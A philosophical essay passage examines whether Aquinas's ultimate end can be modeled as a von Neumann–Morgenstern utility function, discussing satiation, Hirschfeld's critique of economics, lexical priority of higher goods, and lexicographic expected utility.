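An outcome in decision theory is more like the attainment of a thing than the thing itself. Anna's scale assigns a number to a day at the sea, not to the sea itself. To represent a miser's choices, we need only outcomes in which he has more or less money, and money appears only in the descriptions of those outcomes.

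In *The Attainment of Beatitude*, Aquinas writes that beatitude is an activity, and that its object, rather than the person engaged in it, determines what kind of activity it is. Two people who gaze with equal contentment, one at God and the other at a pile of gold, are therefore engaged in different activities. A utility function could still give both outcomes the same number.

Aquinas has an argument that counts against making utility an end by supposing that people ultimately want their preferences satisfied. The first thing anyone sees cannot be the act of seeing, he says, because all seeing is of something visible, such as a color. In the same way, the first thing anyone wants cannot be the act of wanting. Someone whose only wish was to have his wishes met would have nothing to wish for. Anna wants to go to the sea rather than to have a utility of 1, which is the number we gave to her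 going.

### What explains what

Aquinas explains choices by ends. He writes that an agent who was not fixed on some effect would not do one thing rather than another, so he puts the end first among causes. Someone sees good in a thing, the good arouses a desire, and the desire leads to an act. The usual reading of utility reverses this order of explanation. It starts with Anna's preferences and derives her utility numbers from them, and the numbers have no effect on what she does.

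Ralph Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes two interpretations of utility. On the formalist interpretation, the only psychological facts are about how an agent ranks her options, and a utility function redescribes that ranking. On the realist interpretation, how strongly she prefers one option to another is a further fact about her mind. Her ranking is evidence of that strength but does not constitute it.

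A formalist would say that 0.68 being greater than 0.6 does not explain why Anna accepted the lift in the unreliable car. Both numbers are based on her other preferences, so the comparison shows only that accepting the lift is consistent with them. Aquinas would look for an explanation in what she hopes to find at the sea, such as swimming or quiet.

On the realist view, utility measures how strongly Anna wants each outcome. Her strong desire for the sea can then help to cause her choice, and the numbers describe something that existed before anyone offered her a gamble. The realist also depends less on the axioms. Wedgwood points out that the usual proofs need an agent with infinitely many preferences, which he doubts any human being could have. A formalist then has to admit that real people may have no unique utility function, but a realist can hold that they do have one, even though the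 theorem doesn't establish it.

This brings utility closer to an end, but a strong desire is still different from its object. Aquinas would ask why Anna wants the sea so much, and he would expect the answer to name something she sees as good about it. Her desire may also be far stronger than that good warrants, as a glutton's is.

Wedgwood's own position comes closer still. He defends a neo-Aristotelian approach, on which a rational choice maximizes the expected value of a kind of objective goodness, over a neo-Humean one, on which it maximizes the expected value of the agent's own preferences. If he is right, the numbers measure something that a person can be mistaken about, and a miser whose preferences are perfectly consistent may still be choosing badly. Aquinas would agree, but in speaking of a first mover he also claims that lesser goods attract us only because of their connection with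 one greater good. Outcomes could have definite amounts of goodness even if the goods in them were not connected in this way.

### The best case that they are the same

The strongest argument for identifying the ultimate end with a utility function begins with the formal end, the bare idea of complete fulfillment that everyone wills. If a function F measures how far each outcome fulfills the person choosing, then Aquinas's thesis that people will everything for the sake of fulfillment becomes the claim that they prefer outcomes with higher F. People with different material ends have different functions. A glutton's is highest where he eats best, and a miser's is highest where he is richest. The formal end and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem both have no particular content until a person supplies it.

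Some of what Aquinas writes can be treated this way. *80,000 Hours for the Common Good* (2021), a Thomist's appraisal of effective altruism, interprets Aquinas's case against bodily pleasure as an argument about the order of preferences. On this reading, bodily pleasure is finite and leaves people wanting more, while God satisfies desire completely, even without bodily pleasure. The utility function of a person whose affections are well ordered, in Aquinas's sense, could then serve as the standard for everyone else's.

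F and a vNM utility function can differ even when they rank every outcome in the same order. Suppose Anna and her brother agree that a day at the museum is exactly halfway in fulfillment between a day at home and a day at the sea. For both of them, F is then 0 for home, 0.5 for the museum and 1 for the sea. Anna will give up the museum for a gamble between the sea and home only if the chance of the sea is at least 60 percent. Her brother, who is bolder, requires only 50 percent. If both satisfy the four axioms, and utility is also set to 0 for home and 1 for the sea, the museum has a utility of 0.6 for Anna and 0.5 for her brother, even though F is the same for both.

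To make the two measures coincide, we would have to assume that a rational person takes exactly those gambles that offer the most fulfillment on average. This is a substantive claim about risk, and Anna's caution is not obviously a mistake. Neither the axioms nor the idea of complete fulfillment implies the assumption. The idea of complete fulfillment concerns what people want, not what risks they should take to get it.

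We could instead make the claim true by definition, and say that to prefer one option to another just is to expect more fulfillment from it. Wedgwood considers a similar definition with money in place of fulfillment. "Preferences" so defined satisfy the axioms automatically, because averages of money are transitive and behave as independence requires. But they lose their connection with sensible choice. He uses the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average payoff is

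½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit, so a person who always chose the highest average would pay any price for a ticket.

Fulfillment is a better candidate than money because, on Aquinas's view, people do choose things as fulfilling. But Wedgwood also objects to both candidates that if preferring an option already means that it has a higher expectation of some quantity, then that quantity ranks the options and utility is redundant. The best argument that the ultimate end is a utility function therefore succeeds only by replacing the utility function with a measure of fulfillment, which we would have to get independently.

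### One for attaining the end, zero for missing it

A simpler translation avoids degrees of fulfillment altogether. Give every outcome in which a person attains his ultimate end the number 1, and every other outcome 0. The expected utility of a lottery L is then

EU(L) = P(end attained) × 1 + P(end missed) × 0 = P(end attained).

An agent with this function always chooses whatever gives him the best chance of attaining his end. Suppose a student's ultimate end were to become a nurse. If a textbook would raise her chance of qualifying from 0.6 to 0.7, having it is worth 0.1 to her, and a more beautiful edition is worth no more.

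This agent satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms allow a person to live for one thing. She can compare any two lotteries by their chances of success, which makes her preferences complete and transitive. If lottery A gives a 90 percent chance of success, B 50 percent and C 10 percent, then an even chance of A or C is as good to her as B, as continuity requires. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, changes both chances of success in the same way and preserves their order, as independence requires.

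The translation also captures several of Aquinas's beliefs. Means matter only because of the end, and the scale has a top that a person can reach but not pass. Aquinas also holds that other goods add nothing to beatitude, quoting Augustine's remark that someone who knows God and other things besides is blessed because of God alone. Accordingly, an outcome that includes the end and something extra still gets 1 in the translation.

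But Aquinas thinks that one person can be more blessed than another. Two Gospel passages seem to conflict on this point. In a parable, every worker in a vineyard receives one denarius, however long he worked, while elsewhere Jesus says that his Father's house has many mansions. Aquinas reconciles them with his two senses of "end". The coin stands for the end as thing, which is the same God for everyone, and the mansions stand for the end as attainment, which varies because people who are better disposed to enjoy God enjoy him more.

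Giving all the blessed a 1 ignores these differences. We might instead assign values from, say, 0.9 for the lowest degree of beatitude to 1 for the highest. The function would then no longer give just the probability of attaining the end. A person with these values would be indifferent between the lowest degree for certain and a 90 percent chance of the highest with a 10 percent chance of missing beatitude. Aquinas compares the happiness of different people, but he doesn't suggest any such trade-off between one person's prospects.

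His account of degrees also makes F, the measure of fulfillment, ambiguous. He insists that none of the blessed lacks any good that he could desire, even though some enjoy God more than others, just as a cup and a jug can both be full. F gives all the blessed the same number if it measures how nearly full a person is, but gives higher numbers to those who enjoy God more if it measures how much good a person has. "How far an outcome fulfills someone" could mean either, which is easy to miss because the two usually rise and fall together in this life.

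Assigning 0 to every life that ends without the vision of God is less plausible than assigning 1 to every life that attains it. A woman who never attains it might have friends, good health and interesting work, and treat people well, or she might be sick, lonely and cruel. The translation makes her indifferent between these two lives, but Aquinas does not treat them as equally good. He says that people can have an imperfect beatitude in this life, which consists mainly in acting virtuously and which they can acquire by their natural powers. He also says that it differs in kind from perfect beatitude, so it is not a small amount of the same thing.

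Raising the first life above 0 also creates a difficulty. If we give it 0.01, the woman must prefer it to a gamble with a half percent chance of perfect beatitude and the miserable life otherwise. Any number above 0, however small, implies that she must prefer the lesser good to a gamble with a small enough chance of the greater. Whether Aquinas could accept this depends on whether he gives the greater good lexical priority.

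Aquinas's requirement that beatitude be secure raises a different problem. He argues that a person naturally wants to keep the good he has, so he cannot be at rest while he fears losing it. Real beatitude therefore includes the settled and true belief that one will never lose it. Suppose a man has some great good and knows there is a 10 percent chance he will lose it tomorrow. The translation seems to give him an expected utility of 0.9. On Aquinas's view, he does not have beatitude today, even if he keeps the good tomorrow, because today he fears losing it.

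A decision theorist can deal with this by describing outcomes more fully, so that "keeping the good after a day of fear" and "having it securely throughout" are different outcomes. Secure possession can be the prize in a lottery that decides whether the man ever gets the good, but not in one that decides whether he keeps it. So the translation can represent the risk of failing to reach beatitude, but not a 90 percent chance of keeping beatitude once he has it.

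### The same act for different ends

Two people with different ends can have the same utility function over a short list of outcomes, which suggests that an ultimate end and a utility function are different things. Aquinas gives the example of killing a man for justice or from anger. One executioner might put a murderer to death because the law requires it, and another because he hates him. If the only outcomes are that the prisoner dies or that he lives, both men rank them the same way, so their utility functions over those two outcomes are identical.

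The difference appears when we add more outcomes. Suppose new evidence may clear the prisoner. The first executioner would rather see an innocent man go free, but the second would still rather see him dead. A person's end usually shows in how he would choose if circumstances changed, and a utility function over enough outcomes covers such choices. So the example does not distinguish ends from utility functions, but it does show that we must describe the outcomes in some detail.

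A harder case comes from Aquinas's own theology. He believes that whoever sees God has no desire left unfulfilled, and that nothing else has this effect. Suppose two people both hope for the vision of God. One wants God for his own sake and expects peace to follow, while the other wants peace for its own sake and has learned that only God can give it. If Aquinas is right, every possible outcome contains both the vision of God and perfect peace or neither, so the two people may rank all outcomes alike despite wanting different things.

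One could add an imaginary outcome in which a drug brings perfect peace without God, and ask each of them whether they would take it. The second person presumably would. But on Aquinas's view no such drug could exist, and a preference about it could never affect what anyone does. A function on possible outcomes would miss the difference between loving God and using God, which matters a great deal to Aquinas.

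Such cases are possible because a utility function attaches one number to an outcome as a whole. If an outcome includes both a man's walks and his health, we cannot tell from its number whether he walks to be healthy or wants health so that he can keep walking. We can often work this out by asking how he ranks walks without health and health without walks. This method fails when the two goods cannot occur separately, and the utility function then leaves out a fact about him, which is which good he wants for the sake of the other.

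Hirschfeld makes a different point by comparing Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous financial fraud, with Mother Teresa, who cared for the dying in Calcutta. Their utility functions may have different contents, she writes, but "formally there is no difference in the logic of maximizing utility". The psychologist Richard Beck quotes this remark in Experimental Theology's *Aquinas and the Market*, part of a series of blog posts on her book. She is defending economists against the charge that they assume everyone is selfish. In Beck's example, a shopper who pays extra for fair-trade coffee is satisfying a preference like anyone else.

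The remark about Madoff and Mother Teresa shows that we cannot tell how good a person's ends are from the fact that they have a utility function. It does not show that people with different ends can share a function, since the two have different ones. According to Long's *Humanizing Economics Theologically* (2019), Hirschfeld counts this as a strength of economics but also found it disillusioning. She complains that without some limit on what people may prefer, the model reduces to the tautology that people who act purposively do what seems best to them.

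The same complaint applies to Aquinas's formal end, which sinners and saints share. But unlike the economists, Aquinas also argues about what fulfillment consists in, so he can say that Madoff sought it in the wrong thing. A formalist about utility cannot make that claim, though someone who maximizes Wedgwood's objective goodness can.

Animals illustrate another difference between a utility function and an ultimate end. In *Thomistic Economics*, a review of Hirschfeld's book in First Things, the philosopher Edward Skidelsky reports her observation that pigeons and rats respond to changes in price and wealth as the economic model predicts. For Aquinas, animals have appetites but no will. If a rat's choices satisfied the axioms, it would have a utility function in exactly the same sense as Anna, but it would still not act for an ultimate end in the way Aquinas thinks she does.

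### Attaining a good and accumulating goods

In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that happiness is the most desirable of all things, and that we do not count it as one good among others. If we did, happiness plus even the smallest additional good would be more desirable than happiness alone. Some scholars think he means that happiness already includes everything worth having for itself, while others think he means that it ranks above other goods and can't be counted alongside them.

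Aquinas describes the ultimate end both as a complete good with many parts and as God alone. In *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, he argues that beatitude must be sufficient by its nature. It therefore cannot consist in riches, honor, fame or power, because someone could have any of these and still lack things he needs, such as wisdom and health. Aquinas also counts play and science as parts of a person's complete good. Yet he says that God alone makes a person blessed, and that other goods do not increase that blessedness.

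In either version, it would be a mistake to give happiness, music and friendship separate numbers and add them up. Music makes a life better by its place in that life, so counting it alongside happiness would count it twice, just as adding a decathlete's total score to the ten event scores would count every event twice.

Hirschfeld thinks economists make a related mistake when they picture happiness as a growing pile of satisfactions. In her article on finite and infinite goods, she writes that we best pursue the infinite good by ordering the finite goods in our lives well, so that they reflect it as a mirror would, rather than by accumulating an endless string of goods or experiences. She thinks this takes prudence, which considers a life as a whole and puts unlike goods in order without calculating.

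In her book she connects the economists' picture with insatiable desire. Cavanaugh (2019), in *The Utopianism of the Obvious*, explains that she sees the infinite good in that picture as a quantity, so there is always something better to want. For Aquinas, desire is more like reasoning. Someone working through an argument wants to reach the conclusion, and an unlimited supply of further premises would not help. MercatorNet's *What light does a 13th Century theologian throw on a 'humane economy'?* quotes her asking what good economic growth can do if "we will always be infinitely far from satiety".

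Aquinas separates two kinds of desire for wealth. People want natural riches, such as food, clothing and housing, only up to the point where they have enough. Their desire for money has no such limit, and he blames this on disordered appetite. Skidelsky uses aspirin to illustrate the sort of limit that an end imposes. We want enough tablets to cure a headache rather than as many as possible, since any extra are useless or dangerous.

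### What the theorem allows

The four vNM axioms allow a desire to be limited, like the desire for aspirin, or unlimited. We might give no tablets a utility of 0, one tablet 0.7, two tablets 1 and three tablets 0.9, with the numbers falling steeply after that. A person with this utility function takes two tablets and wants no more, which economists call satiation.

A review from the Independent Institute describes "more is better" as an assumption that economists begin with, but the theorem does not need it. The axioms imply that an agent prefers a greater chance of a better outcome to a smaller one. But "better" means only "preferred by this agent", and she may prefer having less. The review in Public Discourse makes the same objection, and reports that Hirschfeld mostly concedes that the theory of rational choice does not logically imply insatiable desire. She worries that economists without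 a good philosophical education will go from accepting the theory to assuming that desire is insatiable.

The theorem also does not require that every outcome have a better one. In its simplest form it concerns a finite set of outcomes, and an agent who ranks a finite set completely must rank some outcome at least as high as every other. If there are infinitely many outcomes, their utilities may rise without limit, reach a maximum, or approach a limit without reaching it. Suppose a man's utility for owning *n* gadgets is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. One gadget gives him 0.5, two give him 0.75, and ten bring him within a thousandth of 1. He always prefers to have one more, but no number of gadgets gives him a utility of 1.

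That man fits Hirschfeld's description better than someone whose utility grows without limit, because he gains almost nothing from each new purchase and still cannot stop. To represent Aquinas's view, a utility function must have an upper bound that some outcome reaches. Aquinas holds that there is such an outcome. He writes in the first part of the *Summa* (Aquinas.cc) that the happiness of enjoying God cannot be better than it is, just as nothing can be better than God. He is referring to the good that is enjoyed, since he allows that people enjoy it to different degrees.

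Hirschfeld's contrast between ordering goods and accumulating them is also compatible with the axioms, so long as the outcomes are whole lives. The expected utility formula sums over possible outcomes, not over the goods within each one. A life with some music and some study may therefore have a higher number than a life with twice as much of either, and another concert may make a life worse by crowding out something else.

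In a later post on Experimental Theology (2020), Beck compares prudence to arranging flowers, where one looks for balance and proportion and more is not always better. He asks whether a utility function could represent this, since a prudent choice is still a preferred one, and reports that Hirschfeld thinks it could not. His example is a man with an iPhone when a new model comes out. Beck says that a maximizer always ends up preferring the new one, while the prudent man decides that his old phone is enough and so has a preference without maximizing anything.

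The prudent man who keeps his old phone is maximizing expected utility in the theorem's sense. This means choosing an option he ranks at least as highly as every other available option, and he ranks keeping the phone above replacing it. He would fail to maximize only if he thought buying the new phone would be better, all things considered, and kept the old one anyway. A florist who stops at the sixth rose because a seventh would spoil the bouquet is also choosing the best arrangement she can find.

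Cavanaugh calls Aquinas a "satisficer", but the label fits him poorly. The psychologist Barry Schwartz uses the term for someone who stops looking once he finds what he needs, unlike a maximizer, who keeps checking one more website for a better deal. Maximizers often get the better deal, but satisficers are happier on average. This is a good argument against endless shopping, and someone who takes into account the time and worry of searching will often stop early too. But a satisficer settles for something that may not be the best, whereas Aquinas thinks the will comes to rest completely only in a good that nothing could improve on.

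### What survives the reply

Hirschfeld therefore objects mainly to assumptions that economists add to the axioms, above all that people always want more. Those assumptions matter if they shape what governments and companies do, but the reviewer in Public Discourse doubts that economic theory is to blame for greed, since most people who buy too much and work too hard have never studied it.

Part of her contrast does apply to the utility function itself. When Anna has had enough aspirin, another tablet adds nothing, and she loses interest in aspirin. Aquinas says something similar happens with all temporal goods: once people have them, they see how inadequate these goods are, think less of them and want something else. But the more fully people possess the highest good, the better they know it and the more they love it. He quotes a verse in which Wisdom promises that those who eat of her will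 still hunger.

A utility function has the same shape for someone who is tired of a thing and someone so absorbed in it that he wants nothing else. In both cases it reaches its highest value, and nothing more the person could get would raise it. When Aquinas says that beatitude puts desire to rest, he means only the second condition. We could distinguish the two by describing the outcomes differently, but the utility numbers alone would still not distinguish them.

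A person also stops at two aspirin tablets for a reason. His headache explains why the utility function peaks there, and the peak would move if the pain returned. An end in Aquinas's sense is that kind of reason, and a person can use it to work out how much of something to want before he has a settled preference about the amount. The axioms apply to preferences he already has, so he has to decide by other means whether he should want what he wants and how much of it would be enough.

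Some of these questions are about how to deliberate. Skidelsky quotes the economist Gary Becker, who wrote that a married person ends the marriage when the utility expected from being single or marrying someone else exceeds the losses from separation, including separation from the children. Skidelsky replies that a man thinking about divorce must first decide whether to weigh costs and benefits in this kind of decision. If he decides not to, his preferences may still satisfy all four axioms, and a function could then represent his loyalty to his wife as a high number. But he arrived at that loyalty by asking what a marriage is for, not by comparing numbers.

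## Higher and lower goods, and whether one scale can hold them

A man's utility function may assign a high number to his loyalty to his wife. But if he ranks anything higher still, the continuity axiom implies that he would accept some small risk of losing her to get it. Aquinas seems to rule out such bargains for certain goods and to give those goods lexical priority, so that no amount of the lower goods would make up for any loss of the higher. John Rawls coined the term for one way of ordering principles of justice, modeled on the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of the first letter, and later letters matter only between words that begin alike.

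### Texts that seem to give some goods lexical priority

Aquinas comes closest to stating lexical priority when he writes about sin. In *Mortal Sin and Venial Sin*, he defends his view that no number of venial sins adds up to a mortal one by comparing the punishments they deserve. All the venial sins in the world together would deserve less punishment than one mortal sin, because a mortal sin deserves eternal punishment and a venial sin only a temporary one. A mortal sin also deprives the sinner of the vision of God, and Aquinas cites Saint John Chrysostom's view that no other punishment compares with that. He thinks the remorse that follows a mortal sin, the "worm of conscience", is also disproportionate to anything a venial sin deserves. He allows that the punishments are perhaps not disproportionate in the pain of fire.

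Aquinas compares grace with nature in a similar way. In *Whether the justification of the ungodly is God's greatest work*, one objection is that creating heaven and earth must be a greater work than making a sinner just, because justification benefits only one man and the good of the universe is greater than the good of one man. Aquinas replies that the good of the universe is greater if both goods are "in the same genus", but that the good of grace in one person is greater than the natural good of the whole universe. Grace gives a person a share in God's own eternal good, while natural things change, and heaven and earth will pass away.

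For Aquinas, charity is the love of God, and of other people as sharing in the happiness that comes from God. In the articles on the order of charity in the *Summa Theologica* (1947 English edition), he ranks what a person should love, with God first, then the person's own soul, his neighbor's soul, and his own body. A man should put up with bodily harm for a friend's sake, but not sin, even to free his neighbor from sin.

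Ranking one good above another does not give it lexical priority. Anna ranks the sea above the museum, but she might well give up one day at the sea for three at the museum. The order of charity looks lexical because Aquinas forbids sinning for a neighbor's sake, no matter how many sins it would spare the neighbor.

### The axiom that a lexical order breaks

Suppose a woman cares about her friendship with God and her health, and gives the friendship lexical priority. We can write each outcome as a pair, with the higher good before the lower, and put 1 if she has a good and 0 if she lacks it:

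- A = (1, 1): she keeps both.
- B = (1, 0): she keeps her friendship with God and loses her health.
- C = (0, 1): she keeps her health and loses her friendship with God.

She ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C. Now we offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Her chance of keeping the friendship in this lottery is p, and she keeps her health either way, so the lottery is worth

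p × (1, 1) + (1 − p) × (0, 1) = (p, 1).

If p is below 1, even at 0.999999, the lottery offers less of the higher good than B does, so she chooses B. If p is exactly 1, the lottery is the same as A, which she prefers to B. She is not indifferent between the lottery and B at any value of p, but continuity requires that she be indifferent at some value.

The standard gamble, which gave Anna's museum a utility of 0.6, therefore cannot give B a utility. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, then B's utility must be at least as high as every p below 1, so it must be 1. But then B would be as good as A, and she prefers A.

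She satisfies the other three axioms. She can compare any two pairs, and her comparisons never form a cycle. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, shrinks the difference between them in both goods by the same factor, so the better lottery stays better, as independence requires.

Ordinary numbers can still rank A, B and C as sure outcomes, for example as 3, 2 and 1. The lotteries cause the failure. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a longer ranking of this sort, for someone who thinks that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. We could give one person's headache a utility of −1, two people's headaches −1½, three people's −1¾, and so on. The total never gets as low as −2, so we can give −2 to a death.

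With these numbers, a death is worse than any number of headaches. But someone using them to maximize expected utility would choose a 40 percent chance of a death, with an expected utility of −0.8, over one certain headache, at −1. Giving death a much lower number would shrink the risk of death this person accepts but never eliminate it. Smith makes a different objection, that the numbers give different weight to different people's well-being, since each further headache counts for less than the one before.

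### When the higher good comes in degrees

Real numbers can also fail to represent preferences among sure outcomes. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, reports an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. It ranks all pairs of real numbers (x, y) so that the pair with the larger x is better, and y only breaks ties. Debreu proved in 1954 that no function can assign a real number to each pair and preserve this order.

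To see why, suppose that there were such a function, U.

1. For every x, the pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so U(x, 1) is greater than U(x, 0) and there is a gap between them.
2. Every gap between two real numbers contains a fraction. For each x, choose a fraction in its gap.
3. If z is greater than x, then (z, 0) is better than (x, 1). The gap for z therefore lies entirely above the gap for x, and the two fractions are different.
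4. So every real number has a fraction of its own. But mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that nobody can do this for the real numbers. There are too few fractions, so U cannot exist.

Sins are counted in whole numbers, so Debreu's result does not prevent us from ranking combinations of mortal and venial sins on a single scale. We could subtract 1 for each mortal sin and, for all the venial sins together, an amount that grows with their number but stays below 1. The result becomes relevant if the higher good varies continuously, as charity might, since Aquinas holds that it can grow. A lexical order would then have the odd consequence that lower goods hardly ever count, because they would count only between outcomes with exactly the same amount of charity.

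A larger number system can represent Debreu's order. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, proves that such orders have utility functions in certain extensions of the real numbers. These extensions contain infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. If ε is an infinitesimal, we can assign the pair (x, y) the number x + εy. The pair (1, 0) then has the value 1 and (0, 1) has the value ε, and adding ε to itself any finite number of times never reaches 1.

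On this scale, the woman's sure outcome B is worth 1 and the lottery between A and C is worth p + ε. The lottery is worth less than B for every ordinary probability below 1. If probabilities can also differ by infinitesimals, she is indifferent between the two when p is exactly 1 − ε. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proposals to use such numbers allow for versions of the continuity axiom. So a single scale can hold lexically ordered goods, but not the real-number scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern used.

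### Expected utility with more than one number

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had raised the possibility of a lexical theory, and the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked it out in 1954. He proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, except possibly continuity, we can represent them by giving each outcome a vector, or ordered list, of real numbers as its utilities.

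Blume et al., in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, explain how to compare gambles in such a theory. We work out the expected value of each utility in the list separately. With two utilities, u₁ for the higher good and u₂ for the lower, a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is worth

EU(L) = (p₁u₁(x₁) + … + pₙu₁(xₙ), p₁u₂(x₁) + … + pₙu₂(xₙ)).

The agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected u₁ and compares expected u₂ only to break a tie. The pair (p, 1) in the woman's choice was an expected utility of this kind.

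*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation of Hausner's theorem, based on the intervals between better and worse prospects. The proof sorts these intervals into classes. Two intervals are in the same class if the agent would trade one against the other at some odds. The order of the classes gives the order of the utilities in the list. The woman would accept a small loss of health for a chance of avoiding a large one, so both losses are in the same class. She would not accept any chance of losing her friendship with God to avoid either of them, so the loss of that friendship is in a higher class.

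The numbers in the list are less fixed than ordinary utilities. As with Anna's scale, we can change the zero point and unit of u₁. We can do the same to u₂, and also add any multiple of u₁ to it. If we add 100 times u₁, for instance, A becomes (1, 101), B becomes (1, 100) and C stays at (0, 1). The woman's choices stay the same, because u₂ matters only when u₁ is equal. So we can use u₂ to compare her health between outcomes in which she is equally close to God, but not to determine whether health is worth more to her with friendship with God or without it.

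Hausner's theorem shows that someone who gives one good lexical priority can still meet most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements for consistency. Her choices may still not be sensible, and critics such as the philosopher Michael Huemer object that she lets even the tiniest risk to the higher good decide them.

### Why one infinite number is a bad substitute

Smith shows a problem with the seemingly simpler approach of keeping one utility for each outcome and making the highest good infinitely valuable, or its loss infinitely bad. In Smith's example, a patient will die of a disease unless a doctor treats it. Each of three medications would cure the disease but might also cause a fatal reaction, with the chances shown here.

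| Treatment | Chance of death | Expected utility if death is −∞ | Expected utility if death is (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication 1 | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Medication 2 | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Medication 3 | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |
| None | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

The doctor should obviously give medication 3. But if a single infinite number represents the loss of the higher good, any positive chance of that loss makes the expected loss infinite. All four options, including letting the patient die, then come out equal, and maximizing expected utility permits any of them. If each outcome instead gets a pair of numbers, the numbers for the higher good stay finite and medication 3 ranks first.

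An infinite value for beatitude would cause the same trouble. A one percent chance of it would be as good as a 99 percent chance, so a person would have no reason to prefer a life that made it more likely. Smith adds that if one death were an infinite loss, two would be no worse. Aquinas's degrees of beatitude would disappear too, because every degree would have the same infinite value. The woman would also have to be indifferent between A and B, since both include her friendship with God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that continuity fails anyway if any outcome has infinite value.

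Smith proposes a different account of lexical priority, in which headaches matter to a choice only once a person has taken suitable precautions against loss of life. On this account, a death need not be infinitely worse than a headache. Aquinas does speak of infinite differences, but cautiously. He calls mortal and venial sin "infinitely different" in the counter-statement of one article, and writes in the next article's counter-statement that a mortal sin infinitely exceeds a venial one "in some sense".

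### Whether Aquinas means lexical priority

The passage about all the venial sins in the world compares what sins deserve, not which outcomes someone should prefer. Nobody has to choose between one mortal sin and a thousand venial ones if he can avoid them all. Part of the comparison does not need lexical priority, because an eternal punishment lasts longer than any number of temporary ones added together, and all of them have lengths on a single scale of time. The only punishment Aquinas sets beyond all comparison is the loss of the vision of God.

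Aquinas's account of why venial sins never add up to a mortal sin supports the lexical reading better. He denies that venial and mortal sins are two species of one genus. A venial sin is a sin only in a reduced sense, much as an accident, such as a color, has being only in a reduced sense compared with a substance, the thing that has the color. No number of accidents adds up to a substance. He also compares a venial sin to a mistake in drawing conclusions, which someone can correct by returning to first principles, and a mortal sin to a mistake about the principles themselves. A student who understands addition can correct any number of slips in her sums, but if she has misunderstood addition, she has no way to correct them. If mortal sin does damage of that kind, the number of venial sins weighed against it makes no difference.

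The sentence about grace and the universe is harder to interpret. It compares grace in one person with all the natural good there is, but one can imagine a larger universe with more. If that grace had a value of a trillion and all of nature had a value of a billion, the sentence would be true and an ordinary scale would be enough. The best evidence for lexical priority here is again Aquinas's reason, which is that natural goods are changeable and grace is a share in something eternal. A universe a thousand times larger would be just as changeable. The phrase "in the same genus" also fits lexical priority, because it implies that size decides between goods of the same kind, as the second letter decides the alphabetical order of words with the same first letter.

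But Aquinas is comparing the greatness of God's works, and he warns in the same article that a thing can be great either in absolute size or in proportion to something else, as when we call a mountain small or a grain of millet large. Glory, the happiness of the blessed, is a greater gift in absolute terms than the grace that makes a sinner just, but the grace is greater in proportion to what the recipient deserves, because the sinner deserved punishment and the just person already deserves glory. Someone choosing between two gifts would need to know which sense matters to the choice.

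The ban on sinning to save a neighbor from sin is directly about choice. Aquinas explains it by a person's closeness to the good, since a man's own share in the divine good gives him a stronger reason for love than the fact that someone else shares it with him. Aquinas could be forbidding the act without ranking a man's own sin as a worse outcome than any number of sins by other people. Smith notes that some philosophers might accept that enough headaches are worse in total than a death, and still hold that a person must choose the headaches, because acting morally does not always mean minimizing what is bad.

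Aquinas also limits what the order of charity requires. He considers the objection that people risk what they love less for what they love more, yet not everyone has a duty to risk his body for his neighbor. He replies that everyone has the care of his own body, but not everyone has the care of his neighbor's salvation. Charity therefore requires a man to risk his body only when he is responsible for providing for that neighbor. Volunteering in other cases belongs to the perfection of charity but is not required. A man who gave his neighbor's soul lexical priority over his own body in every choice would have to volunteer every time, so Aquinas does not treat his ranking of what to love as a rule for every decision.

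### Lower goods that share in the higher

The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) treat the higher and lower goods as separate items, so that a person can have either without the other, and each is worth the same whether or not he has the other. Many Thomists think the goods of human life are more closely connected. White, in *Truthfulness, the Common Good, and the Hierarchy of Goods*, arranges them by how widely people can share them. Self-love is directed to the good of a person's own life, friendship to goods shared with people he knows, justice to goods shared with strangers in his society, and the love of God to the common good of the whole universe.

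White argues that love of a wider good improves love of a narrower one. People with friends want to live in their friends' company as well as survive, and White considers this a better way of loving oneself. Someone who cares about justice loves his friends better than someone who cares only about his own circle. A person who loves God wants union with God for his friends and fellow citizens as well as for himself. On this view, friendship is good in itself and is also fulfilled through the love of God, so giving it up would be a strange way to pursue the higher good.

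White is responding to Grisez, who objected to a single ultimate end and also rejects this kind of hierarchy. White reports that Grisez accuses conventional natural law theorists of turning the goods of this life into instruments of religion, by which he means obedience to God's will. Grisez holds instead that each basic human good, including religion and play, is irreducible, and that play's goodness does not depend on religion. Many Thomists complain that this puts religion on a level with play. If Grisez is right, neither a single scale nor a lexical order describes the basic goods, and a person may face two of them with no ranking between them.

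White argues well that a hierarchy need not make lower goods mere instruments, since a friendship can become better through something beyond it and still be worth having for itself. He is also closer than Grisez to Aquinas, who writes that wherever there is a first principle there is an order, and that charity ranks its objects by their relation to God. White does less to answer Grisez's own view that friendship and play owe none of their goodness to religion. Two people who never think about God can be excellent friends, and it is not obvious that what is good in their friendship depends on religion.

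Nor does White's account remove the conflict with continuity. Suppose he is right that a person who loses her friendship with God also loses some of the good in everything else. We can then write C as (0, 0.6) instead of (0, 1). The lottery between A and C is now worth

p × (1, 1) + (1 − p) × (0, 0.6) = (p, 0.6 + 0.4p).

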